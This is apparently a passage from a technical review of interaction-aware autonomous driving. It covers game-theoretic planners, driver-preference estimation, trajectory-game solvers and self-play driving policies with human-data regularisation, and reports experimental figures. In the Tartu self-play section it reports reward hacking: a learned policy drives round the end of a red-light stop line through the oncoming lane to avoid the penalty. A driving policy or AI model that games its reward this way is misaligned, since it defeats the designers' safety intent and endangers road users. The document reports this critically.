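The formula becomes misleading when the penalty for a crash is realistic. If a crash counts as a loss of 1,000,000 seconds, the formula gives practically no chance that a driver will carry on into one. But drivers often fail to respond because they are looking at a phone or have the sun in their eyes, and they are not weighing the payoffs. A planner needs a separate probability that the other driver has not noticed the car, and a larger crash penalty should not reduce that probability.

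### Planning through the other driver's response

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that uses the other driver's response to achieve the automated car's goals. The researchers first recorded people in a driving simulator and looked for payoffs that would explain their driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The payoffs combine features such as speed, distance from the road's edges and distance from other cars, each with its own weight. For any plan the car might follow, the software can calculate the response with the highest payoff for the driver, and it chooses the plan whose predicted response best serves the car's goals.

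Calculating a full reply for every possible plan would take too long, so the planner also works out how the reply changes when the plan changes slightly. Suppose the automated car moves *n* metres towards a driver's lane, and the driver can slow down to open *g* extra metres of space. Give the driver a cost, which is a payoff with the sign reversed, of

*g*² + (*n* − *g*)².

The first term is the inconvenience of slowing, and the second is the discomfort of being too close. The cost is lowest when *g* = *n*/2, so each metre of sideways movement opens half a metre of space. The planner calculates slopes like this 1/2 directly from the driver's payoffs and uses them to improve the plan in small steps.

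Ten licensed drivers then encountered a car controlled by this planner in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers added a term to the car's payoff that rewarded a particular effect on the person. When the term rewarded slowing people down, the car merged in front of them and they drove more slowly. When it rewarded moving them sideways, the car straddled two lanes and they went round it on the intended side. At a junction, the car reversed slightly and more people went first. The optimisation produced the reversing, which nobody had programmed as a signal, because the driver model predicted that people would respond by going.

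The experiment shows that a car can influence drivers, but gives little evidence that doing so is safe. Each person faced only one automated car, in a simulator, and the planner used the same set of payoffs for everybody. The model also assumes that the driver knows the car's plan for the next few moments and starts responding to it immediately. A real driver sees only how the car has moved so far, so the planner may predict that a driver will brake before the driver has seen any reason to.

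Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) later found, in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, that planning with payoffs learned in advance was more efficient than treating people as moving obstacles. They then had the car estimate a driver's payoffs during the encounter by actively gathering information, which worked significantly better than passive observation and improved efficiency. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh (2020) gives the example of a car that abandons a merge if the other driver seems distracted.

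Short plans can also miss benefits that come later. Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow lorry, and pulling out to overtake would lose one second now but save ten seconds later. A planner that looks only three seconds ahead stays behind the lorry because it includes the lost second but not the later saving. Looking further ahead in full detail takes too much computation, because each car's possible replies multiply at every step.

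Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical game-theoretic planning for autonomous vehicles*, divided the problem into two games. The strategic game covers a long period but describes the cars only roughly, for example by their relative positions and speeds. It gives each situation a value, such as the value of being alongside the lorry with a clear lane ahead. The tactical game covers the next few moments with realistic steering and braking, then adds the strategic value of the situation where the plan ends. In the lorry example, pulling out now scores −1 for the first three seconds and +10 for the position it leads to, so the car overtakes. The strategic game also lets both drivers keep responding to each other, and it can include drivers whose choices are partly random. If its rough description leaves out something important, however, the tactical planner will aim for the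 wrong situation, even though it models steering and braking realistically.

### How much weight drivers give to others

Drivers often give up a little time so that somebody else can save more, which a model of purely selfish drivers cannot explain. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle *φ* that states how much weight a person gives to another's payoff relative to their own:

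value = cos(*φ*) × own payoff + sin(*φ*) × other's payoff.

At 0° a person considers only their own payoff, at 45° they weigh their own and the other person's equally, and at 90° they consider only the other person's. A person with a negative angle prefers others to lose.

Suppose a driver on a motorway would lose 2 seconds by letting a car in, and the merging driver would save 5. Letting the car in is worth −2cos(*φ*) + 5sin(*φ*) to the first driver, and not letting it in is worth zero. The first driver therefore yields if tan(*φ*) is greater than 2/5, so *φ* must be above about 22°.

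The angle is less useful when both cars would lose the same time by waiting. At the unmarked junction, a driver at 45° does not care who goes first, and a driver above 45° would rather the other went first. The same two equilibria exist at every angle from 0° to 90°, because one car going is always better for both drivers than a crash or a standstill. Two generous drivers can still get stuck, each waiting for the other to go.

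Schwarting and colleagues' algorithm estimates each driver's angle from how they move, then uses the estimate to predict their path and plan the automated car's own. It updates the estimate on the same principle as other beliefs. Suppose the game predicts that a driver at 0° will hold speed for the next second and that a driver at 45° will slow by 1 metre per second. The driver slows by 0.7 metres per second. If such predictions are typically wrong by about 0.5 metres per second, a driver at 45° is 2.2 times as likely to slow by this much as a driver at 0°, and the belief in 45° rises from 50% to 69%.

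Including the angle reduced prediction error by 25% in a test on 92 merges by human drivers. That is a useful gain, but an average error does not show how often the model was wrong about which car would go first.

A planner can also overestimate a driver's generosity when the driver yields for other reasons. If a driver is in no hurry and a 2-second delay feels like only 1 second, the threshold for yielding falls from 22° to 11°. A driver at 15° would then yield, and a planner that assumed a 2-second loss would estimate the angle at above 22°. A driver who slows down for an exit can also look generous. The estimated angle may still predict the next second or two well, but relying on it for the rest of the encounter would be risky.

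*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a narrower term, which counts the inconvenience a car's behaviour causes another driver. Adding it brought the model's predictions closer to recorded human driving. The term discourages a planner from making others brake, but it does not reward the planner for helping drivers it is not inconveniencing.

### Solving a game over whole trajectories

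The junction table offers two choices, but a driver can follow countless trajectories. In a trajectory game, each player chooses a complete path and speed profile, so the solution determines both who goes first and how each car moves. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a game to simulate human drivers. The game penalizes each driver for straying from the preferred speed or lane, accelerating or steering sharply, following too closely and coming near other cars.

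A small example shows how their solver works. Cars A and B will reach the same point 0.4 seconds apart, with A ahead, and both drivers want a gap of two seconds. A can arrive *u* seconds earlier and B can arrive *b* seconds later. The gap then falls short by *s* = 1.6 − *u* − *b*, and the costs are

- for A, *u*² + 10*s*²;
- for B, *b*² + 10*s*².

The solver repeats the following steps:

1. It simulates every car along its current plan. In the first round each car ignores the others, so the gap is 0.4 seconds.
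2. It simplifies the game near those trajectories. It linearises the equations of motion, which means replacing curves with straight lines, and replaces each cost with a quadratic, a formula with nothing higher than squares. The costs in this example are quadratic already.
3. It solves the simplified game for all the cars together, working back from the last moment to the first. Here A should arrive 0.76 seconds earlier and B 0.76 seconds later.
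4. It applies half of this correction, or less if half would make matters worse, because the simplified game is accurate only near the current plans. The gap grows to 1.16 seconds.
5. It starts again from the new plans. The gap grows to 1.54 seconds, then 1.73, and approaches 1.92. The solver stops when the plans have hardly changed for three rounds in a row.

Solving for both cars together keeps A from overcorrecting. If A assumed that B would do nothing, it would plan to arrive 1.45 seconds earlier, nearly twice the change it needs to make.

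The final gap is slightly less than two seconds because each driver accepts a small shortfall to save effort. Designers can instead make the two-second gap a hard constraint. The trajectories each car can choose then depend on what the other does, and mathematicians call the solution a generalised Nash equilibrium. In the example, the two changes must now add up to at least 1.6 seconds. A could change by 0.3 seconds and B by 1.3, or A could make the full 1.6-second change alone. Every such split is an equilibrium, since neither driver can do less without breaking the constraint. A hard constraint prevents collisions in the plan, but it does not determine how the drivers should share the effort.

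The game also has more than one solution for who passes first. If the solver starts from a guess in which B is ahead, it settles on B going first. Each car then changes its arrival by 1.14 seconds instead of 0.76, and each driver's cost is 1.44 instead of 0.64. Both drivers would prefer the other order, but neither can switch to it alone without changing its arrival much more. Khakpour and colleagues note that the solution their solver finds also depends on its starting guess, so that guess helps decide who yields. Their guess has every driver heading for the destination at the preferred speed, which presumably favours whoever would arrive first.

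Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, avoid linearising. Their software scores each pair of plans by adding up how much each driver could gain by changing only their own plan. In the junction table, the score is 192 if both cars go, because each driver could save 96 seconds by yielding, and 10 if both yield. If only one car goes, the score is zero, which marks an equilibrium. The software searches for a pair that scores zero using particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves many candidate pairs towards the best ones found so far. Both orders of passing score zero, so the score doesn't determine which car should go first.

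The two solvers take very different amounts of time.

| Solver | Vehicles | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Khakpour and colleagues | 2 | 1.9 s |
| Khakpour and colleagues | 3 | 5.2 s |
| Khakpour and colleagues | 4 | 10.4 s |
| Naidja and colleagues, 50 candidate plans per driver | 2 | 0.02 s |
| Naidja and colleagues, 160 candidate plans per driver | 2 | 0.05 s |

Khakpour and colleagues describe their solver as faster than real time because it simulates several seconds of traffic in less time than that traffic would take. This is fast enough for a simulator, but a car moving at 10 metres per second would travel 19 metres before the two-vehicle solution was ready. The faster solver chooses from a limited set of candidates and handles only two vehicles. Its developers expect the search to become much harder with more vehicles.

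Naidja and colleagues also tested their planner in a real Renault Zoé on a track in Versailles. The Zoé and a human-driven car approached a junction from opposite directions, and both turned left. In one run, the human driver cleared the shared area first while the Zoé continued at about 2 metres per second without stopping. In the other, the Zoé crossed while the human driver was still far away. Both turns went smoothly, but neither run tested what the planner would do if the human driver insisted on the other order.

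### Fitting the costs to real drivers

Khakpour and colleagues estimated the cost weights of real drivers from recordings of 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C. Their software guesses a driver's weights, solves the game, compares the result with the recording and tries again, making 56 guesses per vehicle. At about two seconds per guess, this would take nearly two minutes, far too long for a car that has to estimate an unfamiliar driver's weights during a merge. A planner on the road would need a faster method, such as choosing from a few driver types prepared in advance.

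The fitted game reproduced the vehicles' positions to within an average of 1.0 metre, but it was given where each vehicle ended up and when. The researchers then predicted the movements of 96 other vehicles from their starting positions, speeds and routes alone, using the average weights of similar drivers for each. These predictions were off by an average of 7.4 metres over about eight seconds.

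A larger test on the original vehicles, with each group predicted from the others, measured how much the game improved the predictions. For vehicles with another car nearby, the error was 7.6 metres when the modelled drivers anticipated each other's responses and 8.1 metres when each assumed that the others would not respond. For vehicles with nobody nearby, the two versions differed by only 0.07 metres. Drivers therefore seem to anticipate each other, but including this in the model reduced the error by only about 6%. About 90% of the squared error in the test on 96 vehicles lay along the vehicle's path, so the model mostly got the timing wrong. Some of the timing error came from traffic signals whose phases nobody had recorded, but timing also determines who goes first. When the researchers supplied the end points for eight pairs of cars, the game predicted the order of passing correctly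 in seven.

A cost function can fit ordinary traffic well and still be dangerous. One weight scales the penalty that makes drivers avoid predicted close approaches. The penalty is 61% of its maximum at a predicted distance of 3 metres but 1% at 9 metres, and in the recordings the typical distance was 9 to 13 metres. The penalty therefore almost never mattered, and for a typical vehicle the fit was equally good whether the weight was 10 or 1,000.

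The weight mattered a great deal when the researchers simulated 93 conflicts much tighter than the recorded ones.

| Weight on avoiding close approaches | Conflicts ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 316 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 1,000, with a much higher penalty for contact and gentler turns | 0% |

At a weight of 1,000, some cars still collided because the penalty for contact had an upper limit, so colliding could carry a smaller penalty than braking. Khakpour and colleagues recommend taking weights from recordings only where the recordings determine them, and setting the rest to meet targets for safety and comfort. Their new settings also predicted the behavior of the recorded vehicles slightly better. However, a planner using weights that prevent every collision in simulation may model people as more careful than they are, making the car more likely to rely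 on them.

### Plans that allow for more than one kind of driver

A planner that is unsure of the other driver's costs, or of who is leading, can prepare for several possibilities. Li and colleagues describe a planner for forced merges that uses the cars' movements to estimate who is leading. Such a planner should not act on the average forecast, because if a driver will either pass in two seconds or wait for six, a plan based on four seconds fits neither case.

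A contingency plan begins with actions that are safe whatever the other driver does, then branches for each thing the other driver might do. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 25 metres from the point where its path crosses another car's. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed for 1.25 seconds before it has to choose between going and yielding. If it instead spends the first second slowing gently to 8 metres per second, it covers 9 metres and then needs only 8 metres to stop. It can travel another 8 metres, which takes one more second, before deciding. Slowing therefore gives it two seconds to watch the other driver, 0.75 seconds more than holding its speed.

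With the junction payoffs and an even chance that the other driver will yield, going at once loses 50 seconds on average and yielding at once loses 4.5. If the shared beginning of the plan delays the car by one second and shows what the driver will do, the car loses 1 second if the driver yields and 5 if not, or 3 on average. How well the plan works also depends on which possibilities it includes. A plan with branches only for a driver who yields and a driver who goes may have no safe response to one who starts to yield and then changes their mind, unless the car keeps enough room to stop.

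### What recorded traffic shows about who moves first

Li and colleagues studied the order of moves in real traffic, using 11,879 interactions between pairs of vehicles from six sets of recordings that covered motorways, city streets, junctions and roundabouts. They calculated each vehicle's expected speed on its route and counted a change as starting when the actual speed differed from this by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds. They called the two vehicles' changes concurrent if they started within 0.4 seconds of each other and sequential if they started further apart. Interactions in which only one vehicle changed speed were neither. The ranges below cover the different sets of recordings.

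| Type of interaction | Events | Concurrent | Sequential | Sequential events with a stable order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another | 6,313 | 45–52% | 41–55% | 80–100% |
| Merging | 3,296 | 44–59% | 34–48% | 81–97% |
| Crossing or opposing paths | 2,270 | 34–55% | 34–53% | 83–96% |

Li and colleagues conclude that no single game suits all traffic. Changes that happen at the same time fit a simultaneous game, and changes that follow a stable order fit a leader-follower game. This supports planners that treat the order of moves as uncertain. But more than half of the events involve one vehicle following another, where right of way is seldom in dispute.

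The figures for stable order are also less impressive than they look. An event counts as stable unless the leader and follower swap roles at least twice, and a typical event lasts only two to three and a half seconds, which leaves little time for two swaps.

Moving first does not prove that a vehicle led the other. In about 41% of the pairs the researchers could assess, the second vehicle made a new change within two seconds of the first vehicle's change. In the other 59%, the second vehicle had already begun to change. The researchers left out pairs in which the second vehicle never responded, so a planner can't use the 41% figure to estimate ε, the chance that a driver will not respond to a merging car.

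About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, which seems too quick for a reaction, since the MotionLM paper allows half a second or more for a driver to lift off the accelerator. Khakpour and colleagues fitted a longer delay, with a median of 1.31 seconds, although their recordings gave only an imprecise estimate. Many of the quick responses may therefore have occurred because both drivers were reacting to the same queue or traffic light, or because one was reacting to an earlier cue, such as the other car's wheel turning.

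Some short recorded delays could still be genuine reactions, because the method records when a change in speed becomes measurable, not when it starts. Suppose the first driver brakes gently, at 0.5 metres per second squared, so the car takes 0.6 seconds to slow by the 0.3 metres per second that the method requires. The second driver sees the brake lights and, 0.8 seconds after they come on, brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which becomes measurable 0.1 seconds later. The recorded delay is 0.3 seconds, although the driver took 0.8 seconds to react. Speed recordings cannot distinguish this case from two drivers slowing for the same queue. Researchers could distinguish them by choosing at random when the first car brakes, recording its brake lights and measuring what the second driver does.

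## Learning to negotiate from human driving and from self-play

The planners described so far rely on payoffs, driver types and an order of moves that engineers choose or fit. A learned driving policy can replace these with a single rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the vehicle observes to a probability for each possible action. Engineers can train a policy to copy human drivers or train it by having it drive against copies of itself, and recent work combines the two methods.

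### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest form, behavioural cloning. The software calculates how far a car moved and turned from its recorded positions a tenth of a second apart. The policy network receives a description of the car's surroundings at the start of that interval, and training raises the probability it gives to the movement the driver then made.

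A cloned policy can be accurate at each step and still drive badly. Suppose it brakes slightly late at a side road and stops half a metre over the line. Human drivers rarely stop there, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do next. The network is then more likely to choose badly, and a poor choice takes the car into a situation even rarer in the recordings. Other drivers also start to react to the car sticking out, and the recordings don't cover those reactions either. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, notes that recordings rarely show a driver recovering from a mistake.

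Errors compound quickly when a driving policy cannot recover from them. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and takes 90 steps in nine seconds. It spends an average of 0.9 steps in error if it always recovers at once, but 31 if it never recovers from its first mistake. Over 18 seconds, the averages are 1.8 and 97, so without recovery, doubling the length of the drive more than triples the time spent in error.

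Cornelisse and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy for cloned policies. The middle column shows how often the predicted movement was close to the driver's. The last column shows how often the policy, when driving, reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving copied | Close to the driver's movement | Scenes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72% | 24% |
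| 30 minutes | 87% | 37% |
| 3 hours | 93% | 54% |
| 30 hours | 95% | 67% |

Developers can reduce the problem by adding small errors to the training data, as SMART did, or by letting the network drive in simulation and training it to return towards the recorded path. More recordings help too, but they are slow to collect.

### How self-play works

In self-play, a policy learns in simulation from the results of its own actions, and copies of it control the other road users. A typical version works as follows:

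1. The simulator places road users on a map and gives each one a destination.
2. The same network controls all of them. For each one, it receives the nearby road layout and the positions and speeds of nearby road users, but not where they are going.
3. The network gives a probability for each action. The simulator draws one action for every road user and moves them all forward by a fraction of a second.
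4. Each road user receives a reward, a number that scores what has just happened. Cornelisse and colleagues give +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and zero otherwise.
5. The training algorithm makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than expected, and less probable if they led to less. Everyone's experience updates the same network.
6. The process repeats, often for billions of steps.

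At first the cars move at random and crash. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and the interactions get harder without anyone designing them. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum. The policy also learns to recover from its own mistakes because it makes so many of them in training.

The reward sets the payoffs of the game, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. Cornelisse and colleagues' training discounts future reward by 1% for every tenth of a second, so arriving sooner is worth more. For a car 3.8 seconds from its destination, arriving without delay is worth 0.68, and arriving after a four-second wait is worth 0.46. If an immediate collision is worth −1, going is better than waiting whenever the other car is more than 87% likely to yield, so this reward favors taking a collision risk of up to about 13% to save four seconds. A larger collision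 penalty would lower the acceptable risk but, as at the unmarked junction, would not determine who goes first.

### Conventions that only copies share

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a policy that learns to beat strong copies of itself will also play well against people. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that driving, unlike chess, also requires coordination. The unmarked junction has two good equilibria, and nothing in self-play favours the one people use.

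Suppose the copies settle on the rule that the car on the left goes first. They never crash with each other, so their rewards don't reflect the problem with this rule. One of them meets a human driver who expects the car on the right to go first. Both cars go and crash if the automated car is on the left, and both yield if it is on the right. With the earlier junction payoffs, the automated car loses 52.5 seconds on average. Further self-play would not correct this, because the copies never meet anyone who follows the other rule.

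A trained policy also reacts to how the other car moves, so it would seldom fail this completely. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured how much a self-play policy depends on the traffic around it. They ran the policy and a rule-based planner through 1,000 difficult scenes with three kinds of traffic. The scores, out of 100, combine reaching the destination safely with comfort and lane-keeping.

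| Planner | Traffic run by the self-play policy | Rule-based traffic | Replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59 | 45 | 37 |
| Rule-based planner | 29 | 24 | 21 |

The researchers conclude that the self-play policy overfits to its training partners. Overfitting is probably a cause, but it may explain only part of the drop in the policy's score, which was 24% in rule-based traffic and 38% among replayed drivers. The rule-based planner had no training partners, yet its score also fell, by 18% and 29%. The self-play traffic seems to have been easier for both planners.

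### Gigaflow

At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues tested the method on a very large scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A policy trained without any human driving data drove 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

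Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward, though the researchers who designed it call it minimalistic. The terms include rewards for reaching a goal and keeping to the middle of the lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. Gigaflow draws random weights for these terms for each road user, so some drive cautiously, some tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network also controls lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

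Each road user's policy receives its own weights but nobody else's, which makes a fixed convention less reliable. If one driver in ten ignores the rule that the left car goes first, the chance that the other car will yield to the left car is only 90%. That is below the 95% the left car needs at the junction, so it does better to watch how the other car moves. This variety covers only the differences that designers thought of. It would not prepare a policy for a country where drivers flash their headlights to mean "I am coming through", because the simulated cars have no headlights.

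Cars in Gigaflow learned to take turns in merges, get through junctions that had no signals and clear occasional gridlocks, although nobody scripted these situations. In a long simulated test, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. This was a self-play test, so it measures how well the policy drives among copies of itself.

The policy also beat the best earlier results on three public benchmarks. In the largest, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it had caused and could have avoided only five. A rule-based program controlled the other cars in that benchmark, although the scenes came from recordings of real traffic and the researchers describe driving "amidst human drivers". The simulated pedestrians were also unrealistic. *SHRED* (2026) notes that everyone in Gigaflow moves according to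 the same bicycle model, so a pedestrian cannot step sideways out of a car's path. *SHRED* instead trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, with different movements and rewards for each.

### A self-play policy for Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use it on real streets. They trained it on a detailed map with 436 kilometres of the city's lanes. Their August paper, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, is especially useful because it examines who yields to whom as well as how often cars crash.

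In 63 tests, two cars running the policy approached a junction or roundabout and would have collided if neither had changed speed. One was on the main road and the other was on a side road with a give-way line. They never collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of the tests. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy and repeated the tests, which car went first changed in only one. Something other than the lines evidently determined the order, perhaps small differences in speed or distance.

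This worked because both cars ran the same policy. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first. A policy driving the side-road car would also be inclined to go first in more than half of these encounters, and would have to notice in time that the human was not slowing down. Even when both cars run the same policy, 63 tests without a collision are statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 4.6%.

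The reward contained no term for yielding at these lines. Sisask and colleagues explain that they have not yet found a general way for software to detect whether a car has yielded. Slowing down does not prove that a car yielded, and a car that kept going may have had plenty of room.

The policy was also inconsistent at pedestrian crossings. When a pedestrian stood waiting, the car stopped in 39% of 64 tests. When the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, the results were:

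| Car's behaviour | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crossing | 14% |
| Drove across in front of the pedestrian | 15% |
| Drove across behind the pedestrian | 71% |

The researchers count the first and last rows as yielding, which gives a total of 85%. I think this is generous. Passing behind someone is safe only if they keep walking, and a real pedestrian may hesitate, turn back or have a child following. The simulated pedestrians in training also followed fixed paths, so the policy could learn to rely on people never changing course.

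At red lights, the policy sometimes drove round the end of the stop line through the oncoming lane. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the line on red, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the detour avoided the penalty. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. An additional penalty for driving through the junction on red should prevent it. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. In most of the rest, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which the benchmark counts as a violation but the training simulator does not. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights even though, as far as Sisask and colleagues know, its reward was very similar, and they cannot explain the difference.

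The policy could also get stuck when the other car was not running a copy of it. In one benchmark, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while a rule-based car was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, and then neither moved again. Two copies of the policy might have learned that one of them should back up or pull in, but the rule-based car did neither.

Training records show how much a driver depends on the other driver. As in Gigaflow, each car had a random weight for avoiding collisions, here between 0 and 1. With random pairing, about 19% of pairs would include at least one car with a weight below 0.1, but such cars were involved in 49% of collisions. When one car's weight was low, the other's made hardly any difference.

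Some of these faults may come from the project's small scale. The policy in the junction and crossing tests had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and trained on 57 simulated years of driving instead of 9,500. More training could well reduce collisions and clumsy turns. It is less likely to teach the policy that the main road has priority, because copies of the policy that ignore the rule do just as well.

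### Adding a little human driving

Human driving can supply the conventions that a reward leaves out. In human-regularised self-play, engineers first clone a policy from recordings and freeze it. They then train a second policy by self-play with the usual objective plus a penalty for diverging from the clone. At each step, the penalty is the sum over all actions of

clone's probability × ln(clone's probability ÷ new policy's probability).

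This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the clone, when waiting on a side road as a car approaches on the main road, yields 90% of the time and goes 10% of the time. The penalty for the new policy is then:

| How often the new policy yields | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 1.76 |
| 1% | 3.82 |

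The engineers multiply the penalty by a weight that sets how much it counts against the reward. If two conventions earn the same reward, even a small weight can favour the human one. This may be why the method needs so little human driving data, although Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how it works. Training also applies the penalty in situations the new policy reaches, including some that are missing from the recordings of human drivers. The clone's probabilities are only guesses in those situations, but the reward can outweigh them.

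Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies on 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. They then tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes where the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The imitation baseline is a version of SMART with extra training in simulation. A collision counts as at-fault if the tested vehicle caused it.

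| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Scenes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
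| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The resulting policy caused fewer of these collisions than the imitation baseline trained on 52 days of driving data. But it left the road more than twice as often as the policy trained by self-play alone, so the share of scenes completed without either failure hardly changed.

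The gain is clearer in the severity of the collisions. With self-play alone, about 50 of the 213 at-fault collisions changed the vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With the penalty, about 1 of 62 did. The policy trained with the penalty also took longer to finish a scene, averaging 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for self-play alone, and in the researchers' videos it kept longer gaps and yielded more at junctions.

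*TerraZero* objects that such a penalty keeps a policy close to recorded behaviour when the policy could explore beyond it. In these tests, the penalty constrained the policy only loosely. The clone made from 30 minutes of driving completed only 37% of scenes, while the policy anchored to it completed 97%.

The larger uncertainty is whether the policy can negotiate with people, because the "human" partners were recordings that could not respond. A recorded driver never yields to the tested vehicle, so this test favours a policy that keeps out of everyone's way. Some policies trained directly against recordings caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes with recorded drivers, but their collision rate was 0.8–1.2% when copies of them drove together. A policy can therefore have a low collision rate among recordings and still coordinate less well with cars that respond. In the 200 hardest scenes,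 the regularised policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some recorded cars cut in too abruptly for anyone to avoid.

### Larger models and new cities

A clone trained on far more than 30 minutes of driving might help further. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchored self-play to a version of SMART trained on Waymo's large public dataset. This reference model takes in the whole scene, while each simulated driver has only a local view. On Waymo's benchmark for realistic traffic, the resulting policy scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. It was also about 50 times smaller than the imitation model and ran nearly ten times as fast, which is useful for simulating traffic.

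Self-play reached a realism score of 0.73 even with a small reference model that itself scored only 0.64. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy scored 0.725 with 30 minutes of human driving data, and more data did not raise the score. The two projects used different set-ups, but neither result suggests that a much better model of human driving greatly improves realism.

Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding each action according to its probability under the reference model. This reward alone did not improve realism, which was 0.69 with it and 0.70 without it. This may be because, if people yield 90% of the time in the side-road example, a policy earns the most reward by always yielding, which removes the variety found in real traffic. A divergence penalty favours yielding 90% of the time, as people do, and it raised realism to 0.73.

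The realism score is an imperfect guide. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park, while the simulated car drove straight on without touching the kerb. This was acceptable driving, but it scored low for use of the road because it didn't match the recording. A policy could also score well overall and still yield to the wrong car at a junction.

Driving conventions differ between places, so moving to a new city is a harder test. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) present a method called NOMAD. They trained a policy to imitate human driving in Boston, then trained it further by self-play on a map of Singapore, with a penalty for diverging from the original Boston policy. The method used Singapore's speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of its drivers.

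The Boston clone reached its destination in 42% of Singapore scenes. NOMAD's policies reached it in 87–94%, well above the 55% for a policy cloned from 3,200 Singapore scenes. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road:

| Failures in Singapore | Boston clone | NOMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Collided | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Ran out of time only | 20.5% | 6.5% |

A policy can learn which side of the road to use from a map that shows the direction of traffic in each lane. When the researchers moved a clone trained on Singapore driving to Boston, it kept to the left and met another car head-on, and NOMAD corrected this. But a map does not show whether local drivers let others merge or how close they pass to pedestrians. The policy can learn these habits only from the old city's clone, so the penalty may preserve Boston habits in Singapore. Wang and colleagues acknowledge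 that local driving culture is hard to capture this way. In the main tests, copies of the policy also drove all the other moving vehicles, so the policy was not tested among vehicles that drove as local people do.

### What companies disclose about their training

DriveZero comes closer to a deployed system. Xiaomi trained its driving policy by trial and error in simulated scenes taken from recordings, where the other road users either repeated their recorded movements or followed simple rules. In a self-play version, the policy also controlled up to ten of the other vehicles. Across six benchmark tests, the best of four self-play versions averaged 93.11 out of 100, compared with 93.01 for the policy trained without self-play. The other three self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 92.4, so self-play gave no consistent advantage.

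Xiaomi says natural interaction earns no extra points because the other cars in the benchmark follow simple rules. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark cannot confirm it. The same report shows that a score can miss important behaviour. Adding a penalty for running red lights nearly halved violations, from 3.9% to 2.0%, but lowered the benchmark score in all six tests because the benchmark doesn't count red-light violations.

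The company nevertheless chose the self-play version for a small fleet of real vehicles because, it argued, replayed and rule-based cars do not respond as real drivers do. It used its own driving logs to set up the scenes and destinations but did not train the policy to copy the drivers. It also mixed in imperfect output from the vehicles' sensors. The report describes a demonstration on a crowded city street but gives no distance driven, number of conflicts or rate of human intervention, so readers cannot tell whether self-play made these vehicles better at negotiating.

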